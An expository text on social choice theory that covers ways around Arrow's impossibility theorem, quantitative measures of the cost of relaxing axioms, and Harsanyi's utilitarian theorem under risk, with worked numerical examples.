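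We could weaken transitivity further and forbid only cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Any finite set of options would still contain at least one that no other option beats. With three options and more than three people, society could rank x above y only when more than two-thirds of people prefer x. Each person can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps can't all have that much support. But the required majority rises with the number of options. With ten options it has to be more than nine-tenths, and once there are as many options as people, everyone has to agree.

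Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved a more general result in 1977. Suppose a rule avoids cycles, satisfies independence, treats all options alike and never ranks an option lower because more people support it. If there are at least as many options as people, somebody has a veto, meaning that whenever that person prefers x to y, society can't rank y above x. If nobody had a veto, all the people but one could always overrule the one who disagrees. With three people, Condorcet's paradox contains a two-to-one majority at every step, so the rule would produce a cycle. With more people, a longer circle of options would produce a cycle in the same way.

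An ethical theory has to rank far more possible outcomes than there are people, so even if we require only that its ranking have no cycles, someone will still be able to block improvements for everyone else.

### With a restricted domain

A rule needn't deal with preference profiles that never occur in practice. In 1948 Duncan Black identified a restriction on preferences under which majority voting works. Suppose the options are tax rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a complete and transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Condorcet's paradox can't arise, because it requires each of the three options to be somebody's last choice, and nobody ranks 30% last.

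With an even number of voters, ties can break transitivity. Le Breton and Weymark describe a remedy, based on work by Hervé Moulin, that adds imaginary voters with fixed single-peaked preferences. It uses one fewer imaginary voter than real voters, so the total is odd and the real voters still win whenever they all agree. This method meets Arrow's other conditions and Anonymity, but somebody has to choose the imaginary voters' preferences, and that choice can affect the result.

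Black's condition fails even in a simple problem of distribution. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal must choose one of three ways to divide 12 slices of cake, X = (6, 4, 2), Y = (2, 6, 4) and Z = (4, 2, 6), and each wants as many slices as possible. Bob and Cal prefer Y to X, Ann and Bob prefer X to Z, and Ann and Cal prefer Z to Y, so majority voting produces a cycle.

The cake problem has another way out because we know in advance that everyone wants more, so only one preference profile is possible. Independence only restricts rankings across different profiles, so it excludes nothing here. We could rank the divisions by their smallest share without violating any of Arrow's remaining conditions.

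This no longer works when there are two or more goods and people's tastes differ. Suppose everyone gets 1 loaf and 4 fish in one outcome, 2 loaves and 2 fish in another, and 4 loaves and 1 fish in a third. People who always want more of both goods could rank these outcomes in any order, depending on how much they like bread and fish. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to the three outcomes, and one person must be a dictator over them. Two such sets that share two outcomes must have the same dictator, so a chain of overlapping sets extends that person's power to more outcomes.

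Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, report that by arguments of this kind, Arrow's impossibility still holds for the division of two or more goods, provided that everyone always receives a positive amount of something. It also holds for choices about two or more public goods, such as parks and street lighting. They conclude that economic restrictions on preferences are not a satisfactory way out unless the options differ along a single dimension. A restriction strong enough to work would allow little variation in people's preferences.

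### Without independence

The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option points for its position in each person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three people rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If those two people move C to last place, their ranking becomes B-A-C, and A wins by 8 points to 7. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, so the Borda count violates independence.

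The winner also depends on whether C is on the list. If the five people had ranked only A and B, A would have won by 3 to 2. Adding C makes B win, even though all five prefer B to C.

Voters can also gain by lying under this rule. If the two people's real ranking is B-A-C, they can get B elected by claiming to prefer C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Borda answered this objection by saying his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who proposed similar methods centuries earlier, recommended that voters swear an oath to tell the truth.

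Whether people report their preferences honestly matters less to a philosopher who is judging outcomes and already knows what those preferences are. A more serious problem is that the Borda count treats the number of options a person ranks between A and B as a measure of how much the choice between them matters to that person. That number depends on which other options are on the list.

Other rules use the extra information more carefully. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a basket of fruit. Bob envies Ann if he would prefer an outcome in which they swapped baskets. Arrow's independence prevents a rule from using that preference when it compares any other pair of outcomes, so the rule can't favour envy-free distributions.

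Marc Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, under which the ranking of x and y may also depend on which outcomes each person finds exactly as good as x or y. We could then ask what fraction of a standard basket each person would find as good as their own basket. If Ann's answer is 60% and Bob's is 40%, we give priority to Bob. We don't need to compare how happy they are, but a different standard basket could give Ann priority, so we would need a moral reason for choosing one basket over another.

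D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that Arrow's independence condition combines two restrictions. The independence condition for welfare tables prevents a rule from using levels of well-being in other outcomes when it ranks two outcomes. The ordinal restriction allows the rule to use only each person's own ordering. The Borda count drops the first restriction, while Sen's approach keeps it and drops the second.

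### With comparisons between people

Measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if we can compare Ann's gains with her own losses but not with Bob's. Doubling the numbers on Bob's scale then changes nothing meaningful. The proof that Strong Pareto, Anonymity and the ordinal restriction are inconsistent used that doubling, so the same contradiction arises here.

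Sen specifies which changes to the welfare numbers must leave the ranking unaffected. If we accept more comparisons as meaningful, fewer changes have to meet this condition, so more rules are available. In the table, a stretch is any change of scale that keeps the numbers in the same order.

| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules available |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own levels | A separate stretch for each person | Only dictatorships |
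| Each person's own gains and losses | Adding a separate constant and multiplying by a separate positive factor for each person | Only dictatorships |
| Levels between people | The same stretch for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
| Gains and losses between people | Adding a separate constant for each person, multiplying by the same factor for everyone | Total utilitarianism |
| Levels, gains and losses between people | Adding the same constant and multiplying by the same factor for everyone | All three, and sums weighted by people's rank from worst off to best off |
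| The same, with a meaningful zero | Multiplying by the same factor for everyone | Also prioritarian sums, such as the sum of square roots |

Suppose the profiles are x = (3, 8) and y = (6, 5). Maximin ranks y higher, because y's lowest level is 5 and x's is 3. Squaring every number gives (9, 64) and (36, 25), and maximin still ranks y higher. Total utilitarianism ranks the original profiles equally, since both add up to 11, but ranks x higher after the squaring, by 73 to 61. Total utilitarianism therefore needs more information than a comparison of levels.

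If we instead add 10 to Ann's numbers, the profiles become (13, 8) and (16, 5). Their sums are still equal, so total utilitarianism still ranks them equally. But Bob is now the worst-off person in both, so maximin now ranks x higher. Maximin therefore requires comparisons of people's utility levels, which total utilitarianism does not need.

Even a crude comparison between people can avoid Arrow's result. If we know only whether each person is above or below a poverty line, we can rank outcomes by how few people are below it. One person's preferences then have to break the ties, which makes the rule hard to defend. Alternatively, people can grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this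 kind of voting. However, people have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade, and the median can hide severe harm. For example, it ranks (good, good, terrible) above (acceptable, acceptable, acceptable).

### Three characterisations

The next three theorems show which further axioms lead to total utilitarianism or leximin. They all assume a complete and transitive ranking and the conditions of the welfarism theorem, which are unrestricted domain, independence for welfare tables and Pareto indifference. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved the result about utilitarianism.

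| Axioms | Total utilitarianism (d'Aspremont and Gevers) | Leximin (d'Aspremont and Gevers) | Leximin (Hammond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Strong Pareto |
| Equal treatment | Anonymity | Minimal individual symmetry | Anonymity |
| Comparisons | Unit comparability | Level comparability | No restriction |
| Priority for the worse off | None | Minimal equity | Hammond Equity |
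| Separability | Not assumed | Assumed | Not assumed |

d'Aspremont and Gevers's leximin theorem requires at least three people. Minimal individual symmetry is weaker than Anonymity. Under it, for any two people there is at least one case in which a gain for one exactly offsets a loss for the other. Minimal equity requires at least one case in which a worse-off person's gain justifies a better-off person's loss, with the better-off person remaining ahead.

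The proof for utilitarianism, which goes back to John Milnor, repeats the subtraction step from the two-person case. Take (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7), which both add up to 12. Subtracting the smaller number in each position gives (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which Anonymity lets us rearrange as (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Subtracting again gives (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). These are equally good by Anonymity, so the original profiles are too. Weak Pareto is enough to rank profiles with different sums, because we can lower everyone in the profile with the larger sum by the same amount until the sums match.

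Level comparability turns mild priority for the worse off into absolute priority, because a rule that can use only the order of levels can't distinguish a small loss from an enormous one. Suppose we accept one change in which Ann rises from 1 to 2 and Bob falls from 10 to 5. We can stretch the scale so that 1 stays at 1, 2 becomes 1.001, 5 becomes 1.002 and 10 becomes 1,000,000. The order of the levels hasn't changed, so the ranking must stay the same. A gain of 0.001 for Ann now justifies a loss of almost a million for Bob. Given separability and Anonymity, this holds for any two people, whatever the levels of the others.

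Gains and losses may be comparable as well as levels, even if the scale has no meaningful zero. For this case, Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, with three or more people, any rule satisfying Strong Pareto, Anonymity, separability and minimal equity is either leximin or agrees with total utilitarianism whenever the sums differ. The sum of square roots is a compromise between the two, but its rankings depend on where zero is. It ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally, yet if we add 5 to every number, it ranks (6, 14) above (9, 9). Subtracting half the gap between the best-off and worst-off person from the total avoids this problem but violates separability.

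### Whether the comparisons settle the ethics

Critics can object that these theorems assume what they appear to prove, because a claim about measurement seems to decide a question about justice. Someone who says that we can compare people's gains but not their levels has excluded leximin before offering any moral argument, and someone who says that we can compare only levels has likewise excluded utilitarianism.

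One reply is that the restriction may itself be a moral judgement. D'Aspremont and Gevers allow an observer to ignore some comparisons for moral reasons, even when the information is available. A utilitarian might know who is worse off and still hold that a gain matters equally whoever receives it. This reply makes the argument's moral premise explicit, but it also makes the argument less persuasive, because defenders of leximin reject that premise.

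d'Aspremont and Gevers also think that moral intuition is of little help in judging these restrictions directly. They prefer to look at what follows when we combine them with other axioms. On this approach, we can reject the ordinal restriction because it leaves no acceptable rule that treats people equally, whether or not we have a theory of how to compare their well-being.

A better reply is that neither theory depends on restricting the information. Hammond derives leximin from an openly moral axiom about gains and losses. Blackorby and colleagues proved a parallel result for utilitarianism, using Strong Pareto and an axiom called incremental equity. Under this axiom, moving a unit of well-being from one person to another makes an outcome neither better nor worse, whoever they are. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will find this appealing as a principle of equity. But it shows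 clearly what utilitarians and their opponents disagree about, without assuming that levels of well-being can't be compared.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns how we measure well-being. Suppose one policy gives two people incomes of 1 and 16, and another gives them 4 and 9. If well-being equals income, total utilitarianism favours the first policy by 17 to 13. If well-being is the square root of income, the policies tie at 5. If it is the logarithm of income, the second policy is better. A utilitarian who cares about income inequality can therefore build that concern into the measure. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that rational people may disagree completely about which measure to use, and that the formal theory can't settle the disagreement.

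It is also unclear what evidence would show how one person's well-being compares with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers assuming that people are equally well off when each gets the option they most prefer. This would put someone who is content with cheap food on a par with someone whom only caviar can satisfy, which seems unfair. Resources or opportunities are easier to compare, but people who think well-being consists in pleasure or satisfied desires will object that this measures the wrong thing.

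Even so, an ethical theory gives up the least by comparing people's gains and losses. The main difficulty is that these comparisons are uncertain, whereas most of the alternatives give up equal treatment or leave the theory unable to judge conflicts of interest. In elections, however, ballots can't reliably show how much each voter stands to gain or lose, which is one reason most voting methods for three or more candidates give up independence instead.

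| Condition dropped or weakened | Rules gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nondictatorship | Dictatorships | One person's preferences override everyone else's |
| Weak Pareto | Fixed rankings, inverse dictators and Wilson's combinations of classes | Society may reject what everyone prefers |
| Transitivity of ties | Oligarchies, including the Pareto extension rule | Outsiders have almost no say, or any one person can block an improvement |
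| Transitivity, except for a ban on cycles | Large required majorities when options are few | Many ties, and vetoes once there are as many options as people |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting on single-peaked preferences | Seldom applies to distribution or to choices with more than one dimension |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The Borda count, rules that use a standard basket | The ranking depends on other options or on the choice of basket |
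| Ban on comparing levels between people | Maximin, leximin | Tiny gains for the worst off can outweigh huge losses for others |
| Ban on comparing gains and losses between people | Total utilitarianism | No priority for the worse off, and disputes over how to measure well-being |

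## Putting numbers on the cost of an axiom

Instead of dropping an axiom entirely to resolve a conflict, we could let it fail in some cases and measure how much more of another axiom we can keep. Economists have calculated these trade-offs for the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Others measure how restrictive an axiom is by counting the rules it excludes.

### Trading Weak Pareto for less dictatorship

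If we limit a dictator's power while keeping unrestricted domain, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, we have to relax weak Pareto. Campbell and Kelly (1993) proved by how much in *t or 1 minus t. That Is the Trade-Off*. For any fraction t, either one person dictates over a set containing at least t of the options, or at least 1 − t of the pairs have a fixed ranking, whatever anyone prefers. The dictator may be an inverse one, meaning that the social ranking over that set reverses the person's preferences.

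If t is 0.5, either one person dictates over at least half the options or at least half the pairs have a fixed ranking. This follows from Wilson's theorem, under which the options fall into ranked classes and people's preferences matter only within a class. Any class of three or more options either has a dictator or is permanently tied. If there are at least four options and nobody dictates over half or more of them, people's preferences can affect each option's ranking against fewer than half of the others. Its ranking against the rest is fixed.

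Six options form 15 pairs, and the class sizes determine how many of those pairs are fixed. The table assumes that no class is a permanent tie.

| Sizes of the classes | Most options under one dictator | Fixed pairs, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 2, or none if people vote within each class | 12 |

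In the fourth row, Ann might decide among A, B and C, and Bob among D, E and F. Society then ranks each of Ann's three options above each of Bob's, even if everyone prefers the reverse. This fixes nine of the 15 pairs, which is more than the theorem requires, but the gap closes as the number of options grows. With two classes of 500 options each, 50.05% of the pairs are fixed.

Cato and Sekiguchi prove that the more evenly a rule divides the options among local dictators, the more pairs it has to fix, which is why the last row of the table has more fixed pairs than the one above it. Their formula also covers a requirement like Sen's Liberalism, which gives each person control over at least one pair. Under that requirement, a rule for three people and ten options must fix at least 28 of the 45 pairs. It reaches this minimum only if one person controls six options and the other two control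 two each.

A similar result holds when the options form a continuum. *Lebesgue Measure and Social Choice Trade-offs* (Campbell and Kelly 1995) also shows that few people can have much influence. As long as nobody is indifferent, we can always pick a small number of people, b, such that everyone else's preferences together affect at most 1/(4b) of the pairs. If b is 5, everyone else has a say in at most 5% of the pairs, even in a society of a million. In the extreme case, ten dictators have a tenth of the options each. Each controls a hundredth of the pairs, so if we pick five of them, the other five together control 5%.

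Weak Pareto is therefore a poor axiom to relax. Reducing the dictator's share of the options by one percentage point means giving up weak Pareto on about one percentage point of the pairs, and a small concession never brings a large improvement.

### Relaxing independence

Campbell and Kelly (1997), in *The Possibility-Impossibility Boundary in Social Choice*, found only one condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, that offers a better trade-off when relaxed. In *Information and Preference Aggregation* (2000), they report that relaxing it even slightly opens a "floodgate" of rules that are efficient and not dictatorial.

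One such rule treats one option as the status quo and gives every other option a point for each person who prefers it to the status quo and half a point for each who is indifferent. The status quo gets half a point per person. The rule ranks options by their points and uses Ann's preferences to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. It satisfies Weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x has at least as many points as y, and Ann breaks any tie in x's favour. Ann isn't a dictator, because she loses whenever her preferred option has fewer points. To rank two options, we only need to know people's preferences among those two and the status quo, which is one option more than Arrow's independence condition allows.

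But if everyone puts the status quo last, all the other options have full points and Ann decides how to rank them. A different tie-break wouldn't help, because a status quo that everyone ranks last gives us no information about the other options. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to them, and someone has to dictate. *Uniformly bounded information and social choice* (Campbell and Kelly, 2009) proves a general version for infinitely many options. If there is a limit on how many options a rule may consult to rank a pair, one person dictates over arbitrarily large finite sets of options, for a wide range of preference profiles.

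The example also treats people and options unequally, because Ann breaks the ties and one option serves as the benchmark. According to *Social Welfare Functions that Satisfy Pareto, Anonymity, and Neutrality, but not IIA* (Campbell and Kelly, 2006), even an extremely weak independence condition rules out both Anonymity and Neutrality, the requirement to treat all options alike. The Borda count satisfies both, but it uses everyone's ranking of the whole list to rank any two options.

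Nondictatorship is such a weak condition that we can satisfy it with a small departure from independence, by considering one extra option when we compare two others. But an ethical theory also needs to treat people equally, and that requires a much larger departure.

### Making cycles rare

We might also keep independence and accept an occasional cycle. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a fair rule will fail for at least one preference profile. With 100 people and three options there are nearly 10^78 profiles, and the rule might fail for only one of them, which few people would worry about.

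Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, showed that in one large class of rules, only those close to a dictatorship can almost always avoid cycles. He assumed that each person picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, and considered rules that satisfy independence and are balanced, meaning that each option in a pair is equally likely to come out ahead. If such a rule produces cycles with a probability below a small number e, it agrees with a dictatorship in all but a fraction Ke of cases, where K is the same constant for every rule. Rules in this class that give all voters the same power produce a consistent ranking at most 91.92% of the time as the number of voters grows.

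*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) proves that unbalanced rules can't avoid the problem either, for three or more options. A rule's distance from the nearest rule that satisfies independence and never produces a cycle is the share of preference profiles on which the two differ. These cycle-free rules are combinations of fixed rankings, dictatorships and votes on isolated pairs, much as in Wilson's theorem. If a rule is at least a given distance from all of them, its probability of producing a cycle is above some minimum that doesn't shrink as the population grows.

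At a distance of 0.1, the minimum that Mossel could prove was only e^(−C × 10^21) for some constant C. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, proved a larger minimum, equal to a constant times the cube of the distance, and showed that this is close to the best possible. Halving the distance therefore divides the guaranteed probability by eight. The constant in Keller's proof is extremely small, so the theorem is informative about how the risk shrinks but gives no useful estimate of its size.

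Keller gives an example of a rule that brings the probability of a cycle close to the minimum, but only by returning the ranking B-C-A almost every time, whatever people want. The rule always ranks B above A. It also ranks B above C and C above A unless an overwhelming majority disagrees. A cycle requires overwhelming majorities both for C over B and for A over C, and these seldom occur together, because only people who rank A-C-B belong to both. If each majority has a 1% chance of occurring and the population is large, a cycle occurs about three times in a million.

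These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption of random preferences. Mossel extends his theorem to cases where each ranking is as likely as its reverse, but people's interests are rarely so evenly spread. Majority voting always produces a cycle in the earlier cake example, and never does when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences.

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, avoid the assumption by using ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. To score a voting method on independence, they remove each candidate in turn and check how often the order of the others changes. In one ward with five candidates, this gives 30 comparisons, six for each removal. The Borda count reversed two and scored 0.93. Single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, reversed eight and scored 0.73.

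A second score extends unanimity to preferences that most but not all voters share. It takes the pair of candidates whose order in the result has the least support, and divides the share of voters who agree with that order by the share who disagree, up to a maximum of 1. In the same ward the Borda count scored 1, so its ranking never went against a majority. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.44. It ranked one candidate above another when only about 31% of voters agreed, counting each voter who ranked neither as half a vote for each. Across all the elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores, even though it fails independence as an all-or-nothing axiom.

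### Counting the rules an axiom excludes

Endriss and Schmidtlein define the strength of an axiom as the proportion of all possible rules that it excludes. Their smallest example has two voters, Ann and Bob, who choose between a and b. There are four possible cases, written aa, ab, ba and bb, with Ann's vote first. A rule assigns each case one of three outcomes (a wins, b wins, or they tie), so there are 3^4 = 81 possible rules.

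The example has three axioms. Anonymity requires the same result in ab and ba. Neutrality requires the result to switch if both voters switch sides, so the result in aa determines the result in bb, and the result in ab determines the result in ba. Resoluteness forbids ties.

| Axioms | Choices left open | Rules that satisfy them | Rules excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Three results in each of three cases | 27 | 54 |
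| Neutrality | Three results in each of two cases | 9 | 72 |
| Resoluteness | Two results in each of four cases | 16 | 65 |
| Anonymity and Neutrality | Three results in aa, with a tie in ab and ba | 3 | 78 |
| Anonymity and Resoluteness | Two results in each of three cases | 8 | 73 |
| Neutrality and Resoluteness | Two results in each of two cases | 4 | 77 |
| All three | None | 0 | 81 |

When Ann and Bob disagree, Anonymity and Neutrality together require a tie, which Resoluteness forbids. No rule satisfies all three axioms, although for any two of them there is a rule that satisfies both.

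Endriss and Schmidtlein divide responsibility for this result among the axioms using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. They add the axioms one at a time and credit each with the rules it newly excludes. An axiom gets more credit when it comes early, so they average its credit over every possible order.

| Order | Credit to Anonymity | Credit to Neutrality | Credit to Resoluteness |
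|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, Neutrality, Resoluteness | 54 | 24 | 3 |
| Anonymity, Resoluteness, Neutrality | 54 | 8 | 19 |
| Neutrality, Anonymity, Resoluteness | 6 | 72 | 3 |
| Neutrality, Resoluteness, Anonymity | 4 | 72 | 5 |
| Resoluteness, Anonymity, Neutrality | 8 | 8 | 65 |
| Resoluteness, Neutrality, Anonymity | 4 | 12 | 65 |
| Total | 130 | 196 | 160 |

Each of the six rows adds up to 81, for a total of 486. The shares are about 27% for Anonymity (130/486), 40% for Neutrality (196/486) and 33% for Resoluteness (160/486). On this measure, Neutrality contributes most to the impossibility.

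### How much the axioms overlap

Endriss and Schmidtlein also measure how surprising a result is. Their complementarity score divides the number of rules the axioms exclude together by the sum of the numbers they exclude separately. Here it is 81/(54 + 72 + 65) = 81/191, or about 0.42. A score of 1 would mean that no rule violates more than one axiom. Of the 81 rules here, 44 violate all three axioms, 22 violate two, and 15 violate just one.

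A low score suggests we could weaken some axioms and still get the same result. For example, we could forbid ties only when Ann and Bob disagree. This excludes 45 rules instead of 65, but the contradiction remains and the score rises to 81/171, or about 0.47. Endriss and Schmidtlein prove that replacing an axiom with a weaker one always raises the score if the result stays the same.

They compare the example with May's characterisation of majority voting, which replaces Resoluteness with Positive Responsiveness. Under that axiom, if an option wins or ties and one voter then switches to it, it must win outright. Only 13 of the 81 rules satisfy it, and only majority voting satisfies all three of May's axioms. The score is 80/194, or about 0.41, so by this measure May's theorem is slightly less surprising than the impossibility.

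### Testing the counts

Most of the 81 rules are absurd. One of them elects a when both voters want b, and b when both want a. Only nine rules always elect the option that both voters want. Of these nine, Anonymity and Neutrality each exclude six and Resoluteness excludes five, so the same calculation gives Anonymity and Neutrality 37% of the credit each and Resoluteness 26%. Leaving out rules that nobody would propose is enough to move Anonymity from the smallest share to a tie for the largest.

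An axiom can also get a share when the contradiction doesn't need it. Suppose we add a fourth axiom, respect for unanimity, which requires that an option win if both voters want it. The original three already contradict each other, but the new axiom excludes 72 rules when it comes first, so its share is about 28%, and the share of Anonymity falls to 20%. To test whether an axiom is necessary, we still have to remove it and look for a witness.

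Even the ranking of axioms by strength can change with the number of voters and options. With three voters and three options, Condorcet consistency, which requires electing any option that beats every other head to head, is more demanding than Neutrality, as we might expect. Of the 216 possible elections, 204 have such an option, so Condorcet consistency leaves us free to choose the result in only 12. Neutrality leaves us free in 36, because choosing the result of one election also fixes the results of the five others that differ from it only in the names of the options.

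With four options there are 13,824 possible elections. Neutrality lets us choose the result freely in only 576 of them, since each choice determines 23 other results. Condorcet consistency lets us choose freely in at least 1,536, because cycles are more common with more options. Neutrality has therefore become the stronger axiom, although the moral case for each axiom has not changed.

Finally, the measure requires a finite number of rules, and Endriss and Schmidtlein leave open how to extend it to infinitely many. This is a serious limitation in ethics, because levels of well-being can vary continuously. Limiting well-being to a finite range of whole numbers wouldn't help, because Continuity would then have a strength of zero. Campbell and Kelly's trade-off doesn't have this limitation, as their result for a continuum of options shows.

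### Why a count isn't a moral weight

An axiom's strength, measured by how many rules it excludes, does not show its moral importance. In the example with 81 rules, nondictatorship excludes only two, the dictatorships of Ann and Bob. An axiom requiring b to win every time would exclude 80, yet nondictatorship matters more morally. Endriss and Schmidtlein do not claim that strength measures moral importance. They study axioms as formal objects and say that any useful analysis has to begin and end with the principles behind the axioms.

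Campbell and Kelly's fractions aren't moral weights either, because they count all pairs of options equally. A fixed ranking that puts universal prosperity above universal misery harms nobody, whereas a dictator over three options could do great damage if those are the three that matter. The fractions also depend on how finely we describe the options. In the example where Ann and Bob control three options each, suppose we add six slight variations of option A to Ann's class. Her share rises from 50% to 75%, or nine options out of 12, although she has gained no power that matters.

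Sana and colleagues are cautious about their own scores for a similar reason. They avoid describing independence and unanimity as axioms of fairness, because a stable method that follows the majority may leave a large minority without representation or respond too little when opinions change. A method with a higher score might therefore be worse for electing a council.

We can use the numbers to test a proposed compromise before arguing about its merits. The theorems show that allowing a few exceptions to Weak Pareto does not limit a dictator's power, and that cycles do not disappear in a large enough population, whatever moral importance we give to the axioms. A low complementarity score suggests that it may be worth looking for weaker axioms that still conflict. We could try to turn the counts into moral weights by giving more weight to plausible rules or to pairs where more is at stake,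 but we would have to settle the moral questions before we could choose those weights.

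## Worked case: sharing well-being under risk

Most choices are between prospects, each of which assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes. The table describes four prospects for Ann and Bob that depend on one toss of a fair coin. A person's expectation is the average of her possible levels of well-being, weighted by their probabilities.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Ann's expectation | Bob's expectation |
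|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| L4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In L1 the coin toss determines who gets the only unit of well-being. In L2 it determines whether both get a unit or neither does. In L3 Ann gets the unit however the coin lands, and in L4 Bob does.

### Four axioms and two clashes

- **Pareto for prospects:** if everyone's expectation is the same in two prospects, the prospects are equally good.
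- **Dominance:** if one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's however the coin lands, the first prospect is at least as good as the second.
- **Fair chances:** L1 is better than L3 and better than L4.
- **Equal outcomes:** L2 is better than L1.

Dominance contradicts Fair chances. Because the ranking is complete, either (1, 0) is at least as good as (0, 1) or the reverse. Suppose (1, 0) is at least as good. L3 and L1 have the same outcome on heads, and on tails L3 gives (1, 0) while L1 gives (0, 1). So by Dominance L3 is at least as good as L1, which contradicts Fair chances. If (0, 1) is at least as good instead, L4 is at least as good as L1 by the same argument. The proof doesn't use Anonymity, so the contradiction also arises for a theory that favours Ann over Bob.

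Pareto for prospects contradicts Equal outcomes more directly. Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 0.5 in both L1 and L2, so Pareto for prospects implies that the two are equally good.

To remove both clashes, we have to give up one axiom from each pair. This leaves four maximal compatible sets. The last three columns give each prospect's score under the witness.

| Maximal compatible set | Witness | L1 | L2 | L3 and L4 |
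|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto for prospects, Dominance | Expected total well-being | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dominance, Equal outcomes | Expected level of the worst-off person | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pareto for prospects, Fair chances | Lowest individual expectation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fair chances, Equal outcomes | Sum of the previous two scores | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The scores show that the witnesses satisfy Fair chances and Equal outcomes wherever the table lists them. The first and third witnesses satisfy Pareto because they use only each person's expected well-being. The first and second satisfy Dominance because they score each outcome separately and then average the scores. If one option scores at least as high as another on both heads and tails, its average is also at least as high.

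The sets these witnesses come from also contain milder rules. We could rank prospects by expected total well-being and use one of the other three scores only to break ties. Each of these rules satisfies the same two axioms as the score that breaks its ties. A utilitarian could therefore accept Fair chances or Equal outcomes without giving up any expected total well-being. But these tie-breaking rules violate Continuity if we extend that axiom to prospects. The extended axiom requires anyone who ranks L1 above L3 to also rank L1 above getting (1 + x, 0) for sure, for some small positive x, so fairness has to outweigh at least a little well-being.

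### Harsanyi's theorem

The first set leaves the least choice. The economist John Harsanyi showed this in a theorem that he first published in 1955, in the paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It relies on expected utility theory, which ranks prospects by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and comparing the averages weighted by probability. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

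1. Each person's ranking of prospects fits expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of prospects fits it too.
3. If everyone ranks two prospects equally, they are equally good overall. If someone ranks the first higher and nobody ranks it lower, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking compares prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

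*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. To sketch the main idea, let V(a, b) be the overall utility of an outcome in which Ann has a and Bob has b, and set V(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two tosses. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both, so the two tosses are equally good.
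2. Their average utilities must therefore be equal, so half of V(a, b) equals half of V(a, 0) plus half of V(0, b). Doubling both sides gives V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
3. As long as Bob stays at 0, the overall ranking must agree with Ann's. So V(a, 0) is Ann's utility multiplied by a positive weight, if we set her utility at zero when she has 0. The same is true of V(0, b) and Bob's utility.

If a and b are both 1, the two tosses in the first step are L2 and L1. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem therefore comes from treating the two as equally good, which contradicts Equal outcomes.

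The proof assumes that any level for Ann can occur with any level for Bob. d'Aspremont and Gevers make the weaker assumption that for each person there are two prospects that differ in value only for that person. They also point out that the weights could be zero or negative if the third assumption covered only cases where everyone is indifferent.

Egalitarians can't escape the result by accepting only Dominance, which is weaker than expected utility theory. Anonymity makes (10, 2) and (2, 10) equally good. Dominance then makes a coin toss between them as good as (10, 2) for certain. Each person expects 6 from the toss, so Pareto for prospects makes the toss as good as (6, 6) for certain. So (10, 2) and (6, 6) are equally good, and equality adds no value. The same reasoning applies to any two people in a larger group. If we add Strong Pareto, the only remaining rule is to rank prospects by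 expected total well-being.

### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which may not measure well-being, as Sen objected in the 1970s. A person's utilities represent which risks are worth taking. If a certain well-being of 4 is better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or 0, her utility can't simply equal her well-being. It might be the square root of her well-being, which gives 2 for the certain 4 and an expected utility of about 1.58 for the gamble.

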